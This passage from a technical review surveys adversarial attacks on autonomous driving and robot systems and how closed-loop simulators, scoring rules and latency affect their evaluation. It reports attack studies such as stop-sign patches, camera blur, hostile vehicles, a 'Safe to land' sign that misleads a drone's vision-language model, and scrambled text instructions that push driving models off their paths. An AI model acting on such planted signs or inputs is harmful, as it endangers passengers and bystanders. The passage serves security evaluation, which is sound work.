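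The simulation also assumed that misses are independent, so a miss in one frame had no influence on the next. Real misses often come in groups, because consecutive frames share the same light, angle and background. Suppose a detector misses half of all frames. If the misses are independent, it misses six given frames in a row 1.6% of the time. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the figure is 30%. Independent deletion may therefore understate how often a tracker loses a sign. But detections also come in groups, which makes it easier for the tracker to start a track. In this example, the chance of four given detections in a row rises from 6% to 36%. The error can therefore go in either direction, and researchers could find out which effect is larger by replaying the filmed sequences in order.

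Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated consecutive missed detections without an attack. Their version of Apollo followed another car toward a red light. They varied the overall detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection, with at least 30 runs per setting. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then leveled off. Gap length had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

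When a pedestrian crossed the road, however, the detector found the person in every frame, but the tracker repeatedly failed to link them to earlier frames and treated them as new. Without a continuous track, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict that they would cross the car's path. As the chance of losing the link approached 50% per frame, the car did not brake. Short interruptions can therefore be dangerous when the planner has to predict where someone is going, even though they do little harm when the obstacle is already in the car's path.

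### Later tests of the gap

An attack that creates a false stop sign changes the car's behaviour only if the car recognizes the sign early enough to react. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested an older attack of this kind, SIB, which fooled the detector it was made for in 98.6% of 1,000 composite images. In ten simulated drives, the car never stopped for SIB's images. A newer attack, with an average success rate of 82.7% across eight detectors, stopped the car in all ten. The paper attributes the difference mainly to distance, since the older images worked only from about 15 meters and the newer ones from 30. That explanation is strongest if the simulated car used the detector SIB was made for, because SIB's success rate on seven other detectors was between 0.5% and 20.4%.

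*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense against the redesigned attack of Wang and colleagues. The simulated car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short window, at least two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for the unaltered sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. Under attack, the undefended car missed more stops at higher speeds, where it had fewer frames in which to confirm the sign. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of them even with a weakened version of the pattern.

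On film, however, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 meters and was 100% effective only between 8 and 4 meters. At 40 km/h, a car would have about 14 frames to confirm the sign between 20 and 12 meters. The patch therefore probably worked from farther away in the simulator than on the road, and neither result can replace the other.

A car with no such confirmation rule can fail more easily. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) had a simulated car apply constant braking as soon as it detected a sign with enough confidence. From 85 km/h, it stopped about 4 meters before an unaltered sign and 10 meters past an altered one, a difference that corresponds to a delay of only 0.6 seconds. The test shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it would happen, because they report a single stopping position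 for each condition and the speed is far above what is usual on roads with stop signs.

Trackers are also weaker against errors that are consistent from frame to frame. Using recorded video, Jia and colleagues compared attacks that erase an object with one that shifts its detected position. When three consecutive frames were affected, the shift misled the tracker in nearly 100% of cases, compared with at most 25% for erasure. The tracker carried the false motion forward after the detector had recovered. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a pattern that gradually moved a vehicle's estimated position by up to 0.70 meters as the viewing angle changed. After prediction and planning, this small but consistent error led to hard braking in an average of 55% or 62% of cases, depending on the software. A low rate of missed frames is therefore no evidence of safety against attacks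 that shift an object's detected position.

An error can pass through every step before planning and still not change what the car does. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes attacks on cars that share sensor data, in which one car sends false data. In one case, the victim's software wrongly predicted that another car would cut in, but far enough ahead that the planner had no reason to brake. The size of the prediction error was also a poor guide to danger. One attack with an average displacement error of 6.64 meters failed because the false path curved away from the victim, while another succeeded with an error of 0.96 meters.

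### Systems without a separate tracker

Tracking is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in some systems that map images directly to a path. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three such systems, NEAT, TCP and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane changed the direction that NEAT's and TCP's models predicted, but hardly changed the steering commands.

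Both systems have a rule that takes over when the predicted path points too far from the next GPS waypoint. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of its steering controller. With the rules active, the car stayed in its lane even when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn. For TCP, they calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town. An attacker with complete control of the neural network's output may therefore not control the car. This protection applies only to steering, since nothing in these systems overruled a false decision to stop.

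Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Deception* that SimLingo, which uses a language model to interpret the camera image and drive, can report a stop sign without stopping for it. They put a pattern resembling a red flower on pedestrians' shirts to make the model detect a stop sign. With one standing pedestrian, the model reported a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 times when the pedestrian wore plain clothes, but the pattern never made the car stop. When two pedestrians each wore half the pattern and walked along with the car, the car stopped in five of ten runs.

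The number of stop-sign reports does not explain this difference. Two standing pedestrians produced more reports per run than two walking ones (26 against 22) but caused no stops. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that walking kept the pattern in view and slowed the car before it reached the junction. Their controls also leave it unclear how much the pattern itself contributed. The walking pair caused three stops in ten runs with an ordinary picture of the flower and one in plain clothes. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the pattern and three with the ordinary picture could easily be chance.

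The evidence from other end-to-end systems is mixed. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches on planners in NAVSIM's single-plan simulation. On one recorded drive, the DiffusionDrive planner's collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. All the collision rates reported for that drive are multiples of one-twelfth, so the rise is probably two extra collisions in twelve scenes. Across all drives, the GTRS-Dense planner had a collision rate of at most 3.7% under the patches, but it did much worse when the attack changed the digital image directly. Its low collision rate under the patches may therefore be due more to weak patches than to a robust planner.

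In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues examined protection outside the driving model. They note that only some patches both mislead OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system with an end-to-end design, and cause unsafe driving. They therefore inserted errors of a realistic size directly into the model's output and simulated what emergency braking and a human driver could do about them. Emergency braking helped most when it had its own sensor, because a brake that relies on the same camera model can repeat its mistake. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, during which a car at the tested speed of 50 mph travels 56 meters. Testing the driving model alone omits both forms of protection, but results obtained with an attentive driver provide little evidence about a car without one.

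System-level results, like detector scores, need to be compared with results without an attack. In the closed-loop tests of *ReasonBreak*, one driving model often left the road even without an attack. An attack could replace one type of failure with another, so the count for one type could drop even though the driving was no safer.

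## What happens when attacks are run inside a driving simulator?

Researchers run most closed-loop tests in simulators because, as Yu and colleagues note, testing on roads is expensive. The study by Sahu and colleagues shows how such a test works from start to finish.

Sahu and colleagues first chose a single route, 1,130 meters long, through dense traffic in a CARLA town. As a baseline, they had each driving agent (the software that controls the car) drive the route without an attack. The two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, are trained models that combine camera images with LiDAR. Both had ranked near the top of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition.

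Next, the tester inserts the attack at a stated point in the loop, which here was between the cameras and the agent. The simulator drew a normal picture, and the test software altered it before the agent received it. The other sensors kept giving correct readings. The agent used both the altered pictures and the correct readings to choose its steering, throttle and braking, and the simulated car moved accordingly. The simulator ran in synchronous mode at 20 steps a second. A drive ended when the car finished the route, ran out of time or got stuck for more than three minutes.

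### Scoring the drive

Sahu and colleagues calculated the driving score (DS) by the rules of CARLA Leaderboard 1.0:

DS = R × P

Here R is route completion in percent, and P is the product of the penalty factors for all infractions:

| Infraction | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.6 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.7 |
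| Running a stop sign | 0.8 |

A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35. Interfuser had this result in one attacked run. In another, it committed the same two infractions but completed only 74.66% of the route, so it scored 26.13.

The published scores match the listed infractions only if P also includes the share of driving that stayed within the route's lanes, which this formula leaves out. In one run, Interfuser spent 45% of its drive outside those lanes, which nearly halved its score.

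Because the penalties multiply, each further collision lowers the score by less. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle removes 40 points, the second 24 and the tenth less than half a point. The score therefore distinguishes good drives from mediocre ones much better than bad drives from disastrous ones.

### Three camera attacks on two agents

Sahu and colleagues simulated three attacks. One imitates the acoustic attack by blurring the images. Another adds colored strips, which electromagnetic interference can produce in a camera's circuits. The third makes small changes to the pixels, within a budget of ε = 4 or 8, that cause object detectors to find things that are not there. Each attack altered the images at every step, every 4th step or every 11th step, which at 20 steps a second means every 50, 200 or 550 milliseconds. The blur did the most consistent damage:

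| Blur applied | Transfuser's driving score | Interfuser's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th step | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th step | 18 | 26.13 |
| Every step | 0.13 | 1.47 |

With continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck about two-thirds of the way along the route. Interfuser left its lane and got stuck after about 100 meters. Both agents failed even though their LiDAR data stayed correct throughout.

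Transfuser hit two vehicles even when the attack blurred fewer than two images a second. Its average distance from the lane center in that run was 0.22 meters, almost the same as the 0.23 meters without an attack, so a tester who measured only lane-keeping would have concluded that the blur had no effect.

The other two attacks had less regular effects, and making them stronger or more frequent did not always lower the score. With false objects, Transfuser scored between 1.13 and 60 and Interfuser between 35 and 70. With colored strips, Transfuser scored between 0.26 and 100 and Interfuser between 12.6 and 100. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the altered pixels happen to cover something important at a critical moment.

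Transfuser's score of 0.26 also shows why the driving score needs to be broken down into its components. In that run, the car moved about 3 meters, committed no infraction and got stuck. Under continuous blur, it drove more than 700 meters, hit 11 things and scored 0.13. Getting stuck can be dangerous, but it is a very different failure from repeated collisions. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports route completion alongside separate rates for collisions, leaving the road, straying from the route and getting stuck.

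### The price of a safety controller

Interfuser has a safety controller, which applies safety constraints before the agent's decisions become steering and braking commands. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to this controller. However, it also made the agent slow. In the run without attacks, Interfuser broke no rules, but it made unnecessary stops and ran out of time with a quarter of the route left, which lowered its score by 26 points.

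A low baseline makes the damage from an attack harder to see in the score. With blur on every 11th step, Interfuser finished the route but ran a red light. The attacked drive was more dangerous than the clean one, but it scored only four points lower because the extra progress almost offset the penalty.

The evidence that the controller helped is also fairly weak, because the two agents differ in more than the controller. A direct test would run Interfuser with the controller switched off, just as Wong and colleagues switched off the GPS rule in TCP. Under continuous blur, Interfuser had two collisions to Transfuser's 11, but it drove a much shorter distance. That is about 19 collisions per kilometer for Interfuser and 15 for Transfuser, although two collisions are too few for a reliable rate. One possible reason for the poor protection is that the controller relies on the same network's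 predictions of where other road users are, and blurred images can corrupt those too.

### When another driver is the attacker

An attack can also put a dangerous driver on the road while every sensor works correctly. Researchers call this adversarial traffic. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-loop platform for testing driving models against it, built from 500 segments of recorded traffic. The models had learned from real camera images, so a generator turned the simulated scene into realistic pictures.

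Each test has two runs. In the first, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and the platform records the path of the car under test. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles, and the platform gives each path τ a score:

Score(τ) = p · c^(w_c) · exp(−w_j · J)

Here p is the probability that a real driver would take the path, c is larger for paths that lead to a collision sooner, and J measures how jerky the motion is. The weights w_c and w_j set the importance of c and J. In the second run, the hostile vehicle follows the path with the highest score. The results include sudden braking, cut-ins and conflicts at intersections.

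| | UniAD, normal traffic | UniAD, hostile vehicle | VAD, normal traffic | VAD, hostile vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| Collision avoidance (0 to 1) | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Staying on the drivable area (0 to 1) | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Driving score (0 to 1) | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

The driving score here combines the average NAVSIM score with route completion, so 0.356 does not correspond to 35.6 on the CARLA Leaderboard. Both models collided far more often with a hostile vehicle present but stayed on the road just as well. Transfuser and Interfuser, by contrast, also left their lanes under continuous blur. Adversarial traffic mainly tests how a car responds to a real danger and a sensor attack tests how it handles false information, so a good result in one test is little evidence about the other.

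Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. The platform favors paths that lead to an early collision, and even an excellent driver cannot avoid a vehicle that cuts in close enough. Geng and colleagues do not report how a planner with perfect information would have done on the same segments, which would have helped distinguish bad driving from unavoidable collisions. The models also produced a new plan only twice a second. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels almost 7 meters between plans, which leaves little room to react to a cut-in.

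The hostile vehicle cannot adapt during the second run because it follows a path chosen based on the first run. A car that brakes a little earlier the second time may avoid a collision that an attacker able to adjust its path would still have caused.

### Driving models built on language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and respond in text. Some driving systems use them to interpret the scene and choose what to do. This may help in unusual situations, but it also gives attackers new ways to attack the system, such as a written sign or a garbled instruction.

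Some of these models drive poorly even without an attack. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested four of them (DriveLM, Dolphins, EM-VLM4AD and OmniDrive) on Bench2Drive in *Bench2ADVLM*. The models produce descriptions or high-level commands, so a second, general-purpose model translated their outputs into steering, throttle and braking. Driving scores were between 33 and 44, and the models successfully completed only 3% to 13% of routes. OmniDrive succeeded on 13% of routes with one translator and 5% with another, so these results depend partly on the translator.

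Other systems do much better on the same benchmark. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a driving score of 87 and a success rate of 72% for a system that outputs a path directly. It also notes that Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 meters long, have one hazard each, and are in towns included in the models' training data. An attack's effects have little time to build up on such short routes.

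Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked the models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD with patterns on roadside advertisements in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the car approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk at 30 kilometers an hour. In the other, it passed a billboard on a highway at 85 kilometers an hour, with a concrete barrier on its right. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating toward the pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the pattern.

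Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they scored recommendations in individual frames and did not report collision counts. A car could receive wrong recommendations in some frames and still avoid hitting a pedestrian at the crosswalk. At 30 kilometers an hour, it can stop in about 6 meters if it brakes hard, so one correct recommendation 10 meters away could be enough. The errors did tend to persist, in unbroken runs averaging six to eight frames taken half a second apart, which makes a collision more likely but does not establish how often one would happen. Collision counts would also need to be compared with runs without an attack, since Dolphins and OmniDrive failed most Bench2Drive routes even then.

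In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), a language-based agent, LMDrive, controlled the car. The test scenes contained misleading features that can interfere with lane perception, such as rails. Across eight scenes with five runs each, the attack success rate was 77.5%, compared with 11.25% in scenes without the features. (11.25% of 40 runs would be 4.5 runs, so the two conditions may have had different numbers of runs.) Each drive began only 5 to 10 meters before the misleading feature, which leaves out most of a normal approach.

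### Instructions in the scene and in the input

A model that can read signs can also be misled by them. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with a simulated drone that had to make an emergency landing on either a clear rooftop or one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

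When one sign had to work across different scenes, the attack succeeded at most 73% of the time on still images of the same task. The closed-loop rate may be higher because the test was easier, since the simulated flights used a single pair of rooftops and repeated the same approach. Burbano and colleagues also report an 82% success rate against DriveLM, but that is the share of still images in which the model chose the attacker's action.

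The drone test compared a misleading sign with no sign. A third condition with a harmless sign of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the words. Tests should also include genuine signs, because a defense that made the model ignore all text would do well in an attack test and still be unsafe on a road. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement but drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign.

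The attacks in *ReasonBreak* change the text instruction given to NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example by scrambling words or altering letters, and leave the camera images alone. These models write out their reasoning before producing a path. In closed-loop simulations of 50 recorded scenes, the attack pushed the car away from its path in up to 72% of cases and changed the stated reasoning in up to 62%. The abstract gives 89% for reasoning, which matches the open-loop results. The simulation applied one random change at each step and did not search for the most harmful one, so an attacker who did search might do better.

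The attacks' effects on the model's reasoning were largely unrelated to their effects on the car's driving. The reasoning often changed while the driving stayed the same, and sometimes the car went far off its path with almost no change in the reasoning. A tester therefore cannot judge the driving from the model's explanation of it.

### Robot arms

Researchers also run closed-loop tests of similar models on robot arms, mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as moving objects and opening drawers. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses four groups of ten tasks and runs each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 runs per condition, far more than in most driving studies.

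Papers define attack success differently. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) counts every failed task as a success for the attack, including tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. *SABER* (2026) subtracts the failures that occur without an attack. If a robot fails 10% of tasks without an attack and 60% with one, the attack success rate is 60% by the first method and 50% by the second. The gap would be much larger for a robot that often fails without an attack. *SABER* limits this gap by attacking only models that succeed on more than 90% of tasks without an attack. It also measures whether the robot takes more steps or breaks more safety constraints.

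An attacker may want the robot to do something specific, which is harder than making it fail. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore records separately whether the robot failed its own task and whether it completed the attacker's. It also checks beforehand that the robot can do the attacker's task when directly told to, since otherwise a failed attack might only show that the robot lacked the skill.

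Some robustness scores come from benchmarks that change the scene in preset ways, rather than from attacks. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) tested robot control programs created with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 on three such benchmarks, all harder versions of LIBERO. After refinement against an adversary, the best system completed 66.0%, 90.5% and 77.8% of tasks, more than published vision-language-action models did on the same benchmarks. An attacker who studied this system might find changes that lower its scores further.

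### What the simulator leaves out

Simulated images differ from real ones in ways that greatly affect trained models. Yu and colleagues measured this by training a vehicle detector on images from the simulated intersections of *DriveE2E* and testing it on both simulated and real images. They used a camera layout modeled on that of the real dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Vehicle detection score |
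|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | Simulated images | 0.632 |
| Real images | Real images | 0.591 |
| Simulated images | Real images | 0.129 |

The detector lost about four-fifths of its score when it moved from the simulator to real images. Yu and colleagues rated the simulated vehicles as 92% similar to real ones and the lanes as 91% similar, so visual resemblance did not predict this loss well. They attribute most of the drop to differences between the cameras, including image processing, compression and resolution. Similar drops occur between real datasets recorded with different cars, so the gap is not entirely due to simulation.

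Image generators narrow the visual gap between simulation and reality but do not close it. When Geng and colleagues gave UniAD generated images instead of real ones, its object-detection score fell from 37.9 to 18.5, while its score for identifying the drivable area fell only from 69 to 63. Both of their traffic conditions used the same generator, so poor images alone cannot explain why hostile vehicles caused more collisions. But poor detection may also make the model slower to avoid a car that cuts in.

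These figures are for normal images, and an attack may transfer better or worse than normal driving does. Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that weaknesses found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems. But the stop-sign patch in *AdROD* probably worked from farther away in the simulator than on film, which is a reason to be cautious about that claim.

Simulated sensor attacks usually reproduce only the final effect. Sahu and colleagues blurred the images in software rather than with a loudspeaker, whose sound would have to reach a moving car through wind and engine noise. Their results show how the agents respond to blurred images, but not how easily an attacker could blur them. The attacker's computing time also does not count in the simulator. *Adversarial Flow Matching* needs about 6.7 seconds to alter one frame, during which a real camera at 20 frames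 a second would record 134 more.

Traffic is the other major simplification. In *DriveE2E*, the other road users repeat recorded movements and never react to the car under test. Yu and colleagues chose this because reactive traffic would make large tests impractical and existing models of it can be unrealistic. In one example, VAD accelerated too slowly and a vehicle behind ran into it. A human driver would probably have braked. An attack that only slows a car down could therefore cause collisions in this kind of simulation that would be rare on a road.

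Missing traffic can have the opposite effect and make the test easier. Recordings made from a car leave out road users hidden behind other vehicles, so Yu and colleagues used cameras mounted high above the intersections. When they removed the road users that the test car's cameras could not have recorded, the driving scores changed slightly. VAD's rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, while TCP's fell from 48.5 to 46.7.

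## What changes when the clock keeps running?

Synchronous simulation pauses while the software computes, so it does not penalize slow software. On a road, the car and the traffic around it keep moving, so by the time a command reaches the brakes, the car has passed the point where its camera took the picture. An attacker who needs a second to compute each change to an image may succeed in a paused simulation but be too late in traffic.

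### From milliseconds to meters

End-to-end latency is the total delay from sensor input to actuator output. It includes the time that data spend moving between programs as well as the time each program takes, as *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out. During an end-to-end latency L, a car at speed v travels

d = v · L

At 30 meters per second (108 kilometers an hour), 100 milliseconds correspond to 3 meters. An invented budget shows how the stages might share that distance:

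| Stage | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Taking and transferring the image | 20 ms | 0.60 m |
| Cropping and resizing | 5 ms | 0.15 m |
| Detecting objects | 45 ms | 1.35 m |
| Tracking and planning | 20 ms | 0.60 m |
| Computing and sending the command | 10 ms | 0.30 m |
| Total | 100 ms | 3.00 m |

The car may travel farther than this before it responds to a new hazard. If a pedestrian steps out just after the camera takes a frame, the system cannot detect them until the next one. At ten frames a second, that wait can add up to another 100 milliseconds, or 3 meters of travel.

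Data can also wait in queues between programs. Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Work-in-Progress*, argue that existing analysis methods struggle with the queues and feedback loops in Autoware, and propose giving each part of the system a local deadline. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists several tools that measure latency in running Autoware systems. One of them, TILDE, also tracks the age of the data in each message. But logging everything uses so much of the computer's capacity that it can disturb the timing being measured.

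*Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes 100 milliseconds as a widely adopted upper limit for perception in city driving. Real software does not always meet this limit. *ADPerf* (2025) measured an average of 128.1 milliseconds for Autoware's 3D obstacle detection alone, during which a vehicle moving at 30 meters per second travels 3.8 meters. In Apollo, the LiDAR delivered 20 scans a second, but the same stage could process only 8.6.

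*Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports much shorter delays for a benchmark that imitates Autoware's timers and messages. LiDAR data consistently reached the collision estimator within 100 milliseconds, and running the processor's tasks in a better order cut the worst case to under 25 milliseconds. But *ADPerf* timed the actual detection software, so the benchmark's short delays are weak evidence about a working car.

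### Deadlines and the slowest frames

Suppose frame k arrives at time aₖ, the system finishes processing it at time fₖ, and the deadline allows a time D per frame. The usual measures are then:

- latency: Lₖ = fₖ − aₖ
- slack: D − Lₖ
- tardiness: max(0, Lₖ − D)
- miss rate: the share of frames with Lₖ > D
- jitter: the standard deviation of the intervals fₖ₊₁ − fₖ

When a frame is late, its slack is negative, and its tardiness is how late it is. Some researchers use "jitter" for the spread of the latencies themselves, so a paper needs to define the term.

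A system can have a low mean latency and still be too slow on the frames that matter most. Suppose system A needs 80 milliseconds for every frame, while system B needs 50 milliseconds for 95% of frames and 400 for the rest. B has the lower mean, 67.5 milliseconds, but it misses a 100-millisecond deadline on 5% of frames, while A always meets it. A car moving at 30 meters per second travels 12 meters while B processes one of those late frames. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for in-car computers, therefore scores systems on tail latency, the latency that only a small share of runs exceed.

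A mean also leaves out frames that the system never processes. In *ADPerf*'s tests, Autoware dropped 6.8% of its LiDAR frames. A dropped frame has no finishing time, so it cannot raise the mean. Testers should therefore count it as a missed deadline.

Tail latency matters even more under attack because an attacker can choose when a slow frame occurs. In ordinary traffic, a slow frame will usually fall at a harmless moment.

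### Comparing the latest answer with the present

A deadline treats an answer that is one millisecond early as a success and one that is one millisecond late as a failure, although the world has changed by almost the same amount. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a score without this cutoff, called streaming accuracy. A detector produces outputs ŷ₁, ŷ₂, … at times s₁, s₂, …. At each instant tᵢ for which the tester has the true state yᵢ, the score uses the latest output that the detector finished before tᵢ:

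φ(tᵢ) = the largest j for which sⱼ < tᵢ

streaming accuracy = M({(yᵢ, ŷ_φ(tᵢ))})

Here M is any ordinary measure of accuracy for single frames. An old output stays in use until a newer one replaces it.

Suppose a camera takes a frame every 100 milliseconds and a perfectly accurate detector needs 170 milliseconds to process each frame. The car ahead is 50 meters away at time zero, and the gap shrinks by 10 meters per second. The table compares a detector that starts on the newest available frame as soon as it finishes the last one with a detector that waits for a new frame to arrive.

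| Time | True distance | Detector that starts at once | Detector that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 48 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 300 ms | 47 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 400 ms | 46 m | 49 m | 48 m |
| 500 ms | 45 m | 49 m | 48 m |
| 600 ms | 44 m | 47 m | 46 m |
| 700 ms | 43 m | 45 m | 46 m |

An offline test would record no error for either detector, because it compares each output with the frame it came from. Measured against the current scene, the average error is 2.8 meters for the detector that starts at once and 2.5 meters for the one that waits. At 170 milliseconds, the first detector starts on a frame that is already 70 milliseconds old, while the other waits 30 milliseconds for a new one. Li and colleagues found the same paradox in their experiments, where waiting sometimes reduced the delay.

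In a test on driving video with 30 frames a second, detectors' average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 100, fell from 38.0 offline to 6.2 in streaming. Tracking, forecasting and better scheduling raised it to 17.8, and unlimited simulated processors raised it only to 20.3. Extra processors let the system work on more frames at once, but each frame still takes just as long.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from several cameras. They note that a result can be up to twice as old as the model's latency suggests, since it is already one latency old when it appears and then stays in use until the next result is ready. They ran the same detectors on a fast graphics card and a slow one:

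| Detector | Fast card: frames per second | Fast card: streaming score | Slow card: frames per second | Slow card: streaming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 12.6 | 0.289 | 3.3 | 0.254 |
| BEVFormer | 2.4 | 0.310 | 0.3 | 0.074 |
| StreamPETR | 26.1 | 0.391 | 6.4 | 0.368 |

BEVFormer beats BEVDet on the faster graphics card but falls far behind it on the slower one. A ranking of detectors therefore holds only for the computer it was measured on, and the same is probably true of defenses. Peng and colleagues' system predicts how objects will move while it computes. On a small computer designed for robots and vehicles, it kept about 80% of its offline score.

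Both studies used ordinary driving data, but the method would also work for evaluating systems under attack. A defense that corrects a false detection but adds 200 milliseconds of delay would score very well offline. Streaming accuracy would also account for the delay, during which a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 6 meters.

### How a paused simulator hides slow software

Streaming accuracy measures perception, so it cannot show how delay affects the driving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, tested this on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. Their driving system, also called SWIFT, needs about 110 milliseconds per decision. The standard test waits for each decision, so they added versions in which the simulated car continued under its earlier commands for a set time before a new one took effect:

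| Added delay | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard test) | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The standard test shows none of this loss. A rival system, UniDrive-WM, needs 2.5 seconds per decision and still scores 79.3 on it, almost the same as SWIFT. The delay test did not include UniDrive-WM, so its score with a running clock is unknown. But a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour would move about 35 meters while UniDrive-WM made one decision.

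Slow defenses also benefit from the pause. SWIFT's driving score fell by about 6 points for every 100 milliseconds of delay, up to 500 milliseconds. A defense that added 100 milliseconds would lose no points for the delay in the standard test, but on a road it would slow the car's reactions on every trip, with or without an attack. Testers therefore need to measure, with the clock running, how much a defense helps under attack and how much it worsens normal driving.

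Another way to restore the effect of delay is to keep the simulator running while the system computes its next action. *DriveWLA* compared a paused clock with a running one on 436 scenarios in the HUGSIM simulator. With the clock running, the overall score fell from 41.5 to 29.4 and route completion fell from 55% to 43%. The collision score, however, improved from 65.8 to 73.3, so a tester who looked only at that score would have concluded that delay makes driving safer. The score probably improved because the car covered less of each route and met fewer hazards.

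This comparison probably overstates the delay on a real car, which does not have to draw a simulated scene. Each cycle in HUGSIM took 1.73 seconds on average, which included preparing the images and drawing the scene as well as the model's computation.

The opposite error occurs when a simulator runs slower than real time. If it runs at half speed, only 100 milliseconds pass in the simulation while a model takes 200 milliseconds to respond. *Reflex* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for robot arms, corrects for this by measuring the model's latency in the real world and converting it with the real-time factor, which relates the simulator's speed to real time.

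Injecting a measured delay into a synchronous simulation keeps the runs repeatable. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) makes the car hold its previous command for as many steps as the computation would have taken. With 50-millisecond steps, for instance, a 120-millisecond computation would make the car hold the old command for three steps.

Injecting a delay can also change how often the car receives commands. In one setting of *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the controller runs every 50 milliseconds and each command takes effect 50 milliseconds late. In other settings, the delay and the interval between commands both grow to 100, 150 or 200 milliseconds, so a drop in performance could come from later commands or from less frequent ones. A constant delay also leaves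 out jitter (variation in the delay), which a tester could include by drawing each delay at random from latencies measured on the car's own computer.

### Several actions from one inference

Vision-language models are often too slow to compute every command. LMDrive, the language-based agent mentioned earlier, runs its large model on every second simulation step and repeats the previous command on the others. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* describes a faster arrangement. The large model updates its summary of the scene five times a second, and a small network combines that summary with the newest camera image to produce a new command 20 times a second.

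To isolate the effect of fresh commands, the study also ran the small network at LMDrive's rate of 10 decisions a second. Doubling the rate to 20 raised route completion from 82.1% to 94.0% and reduced red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometer, although the slower setting had only one run. The driving score hardly changed (34.0 at 10 decisions a second, 32.9 at 20) because the car met more traffic as it drove farther.

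These runs used synchronous mode. They measure the effect of how often the car gets a new command, but leave out the roughly 89 milliseconds that LMDrive's model takes to compute one.

Other systems produce several future actions in one inference, a method called action chunking. If the inference takes a time L and produces H actions at intervals of Δ, the car carries out the last action

L + (H − 1) · Δ

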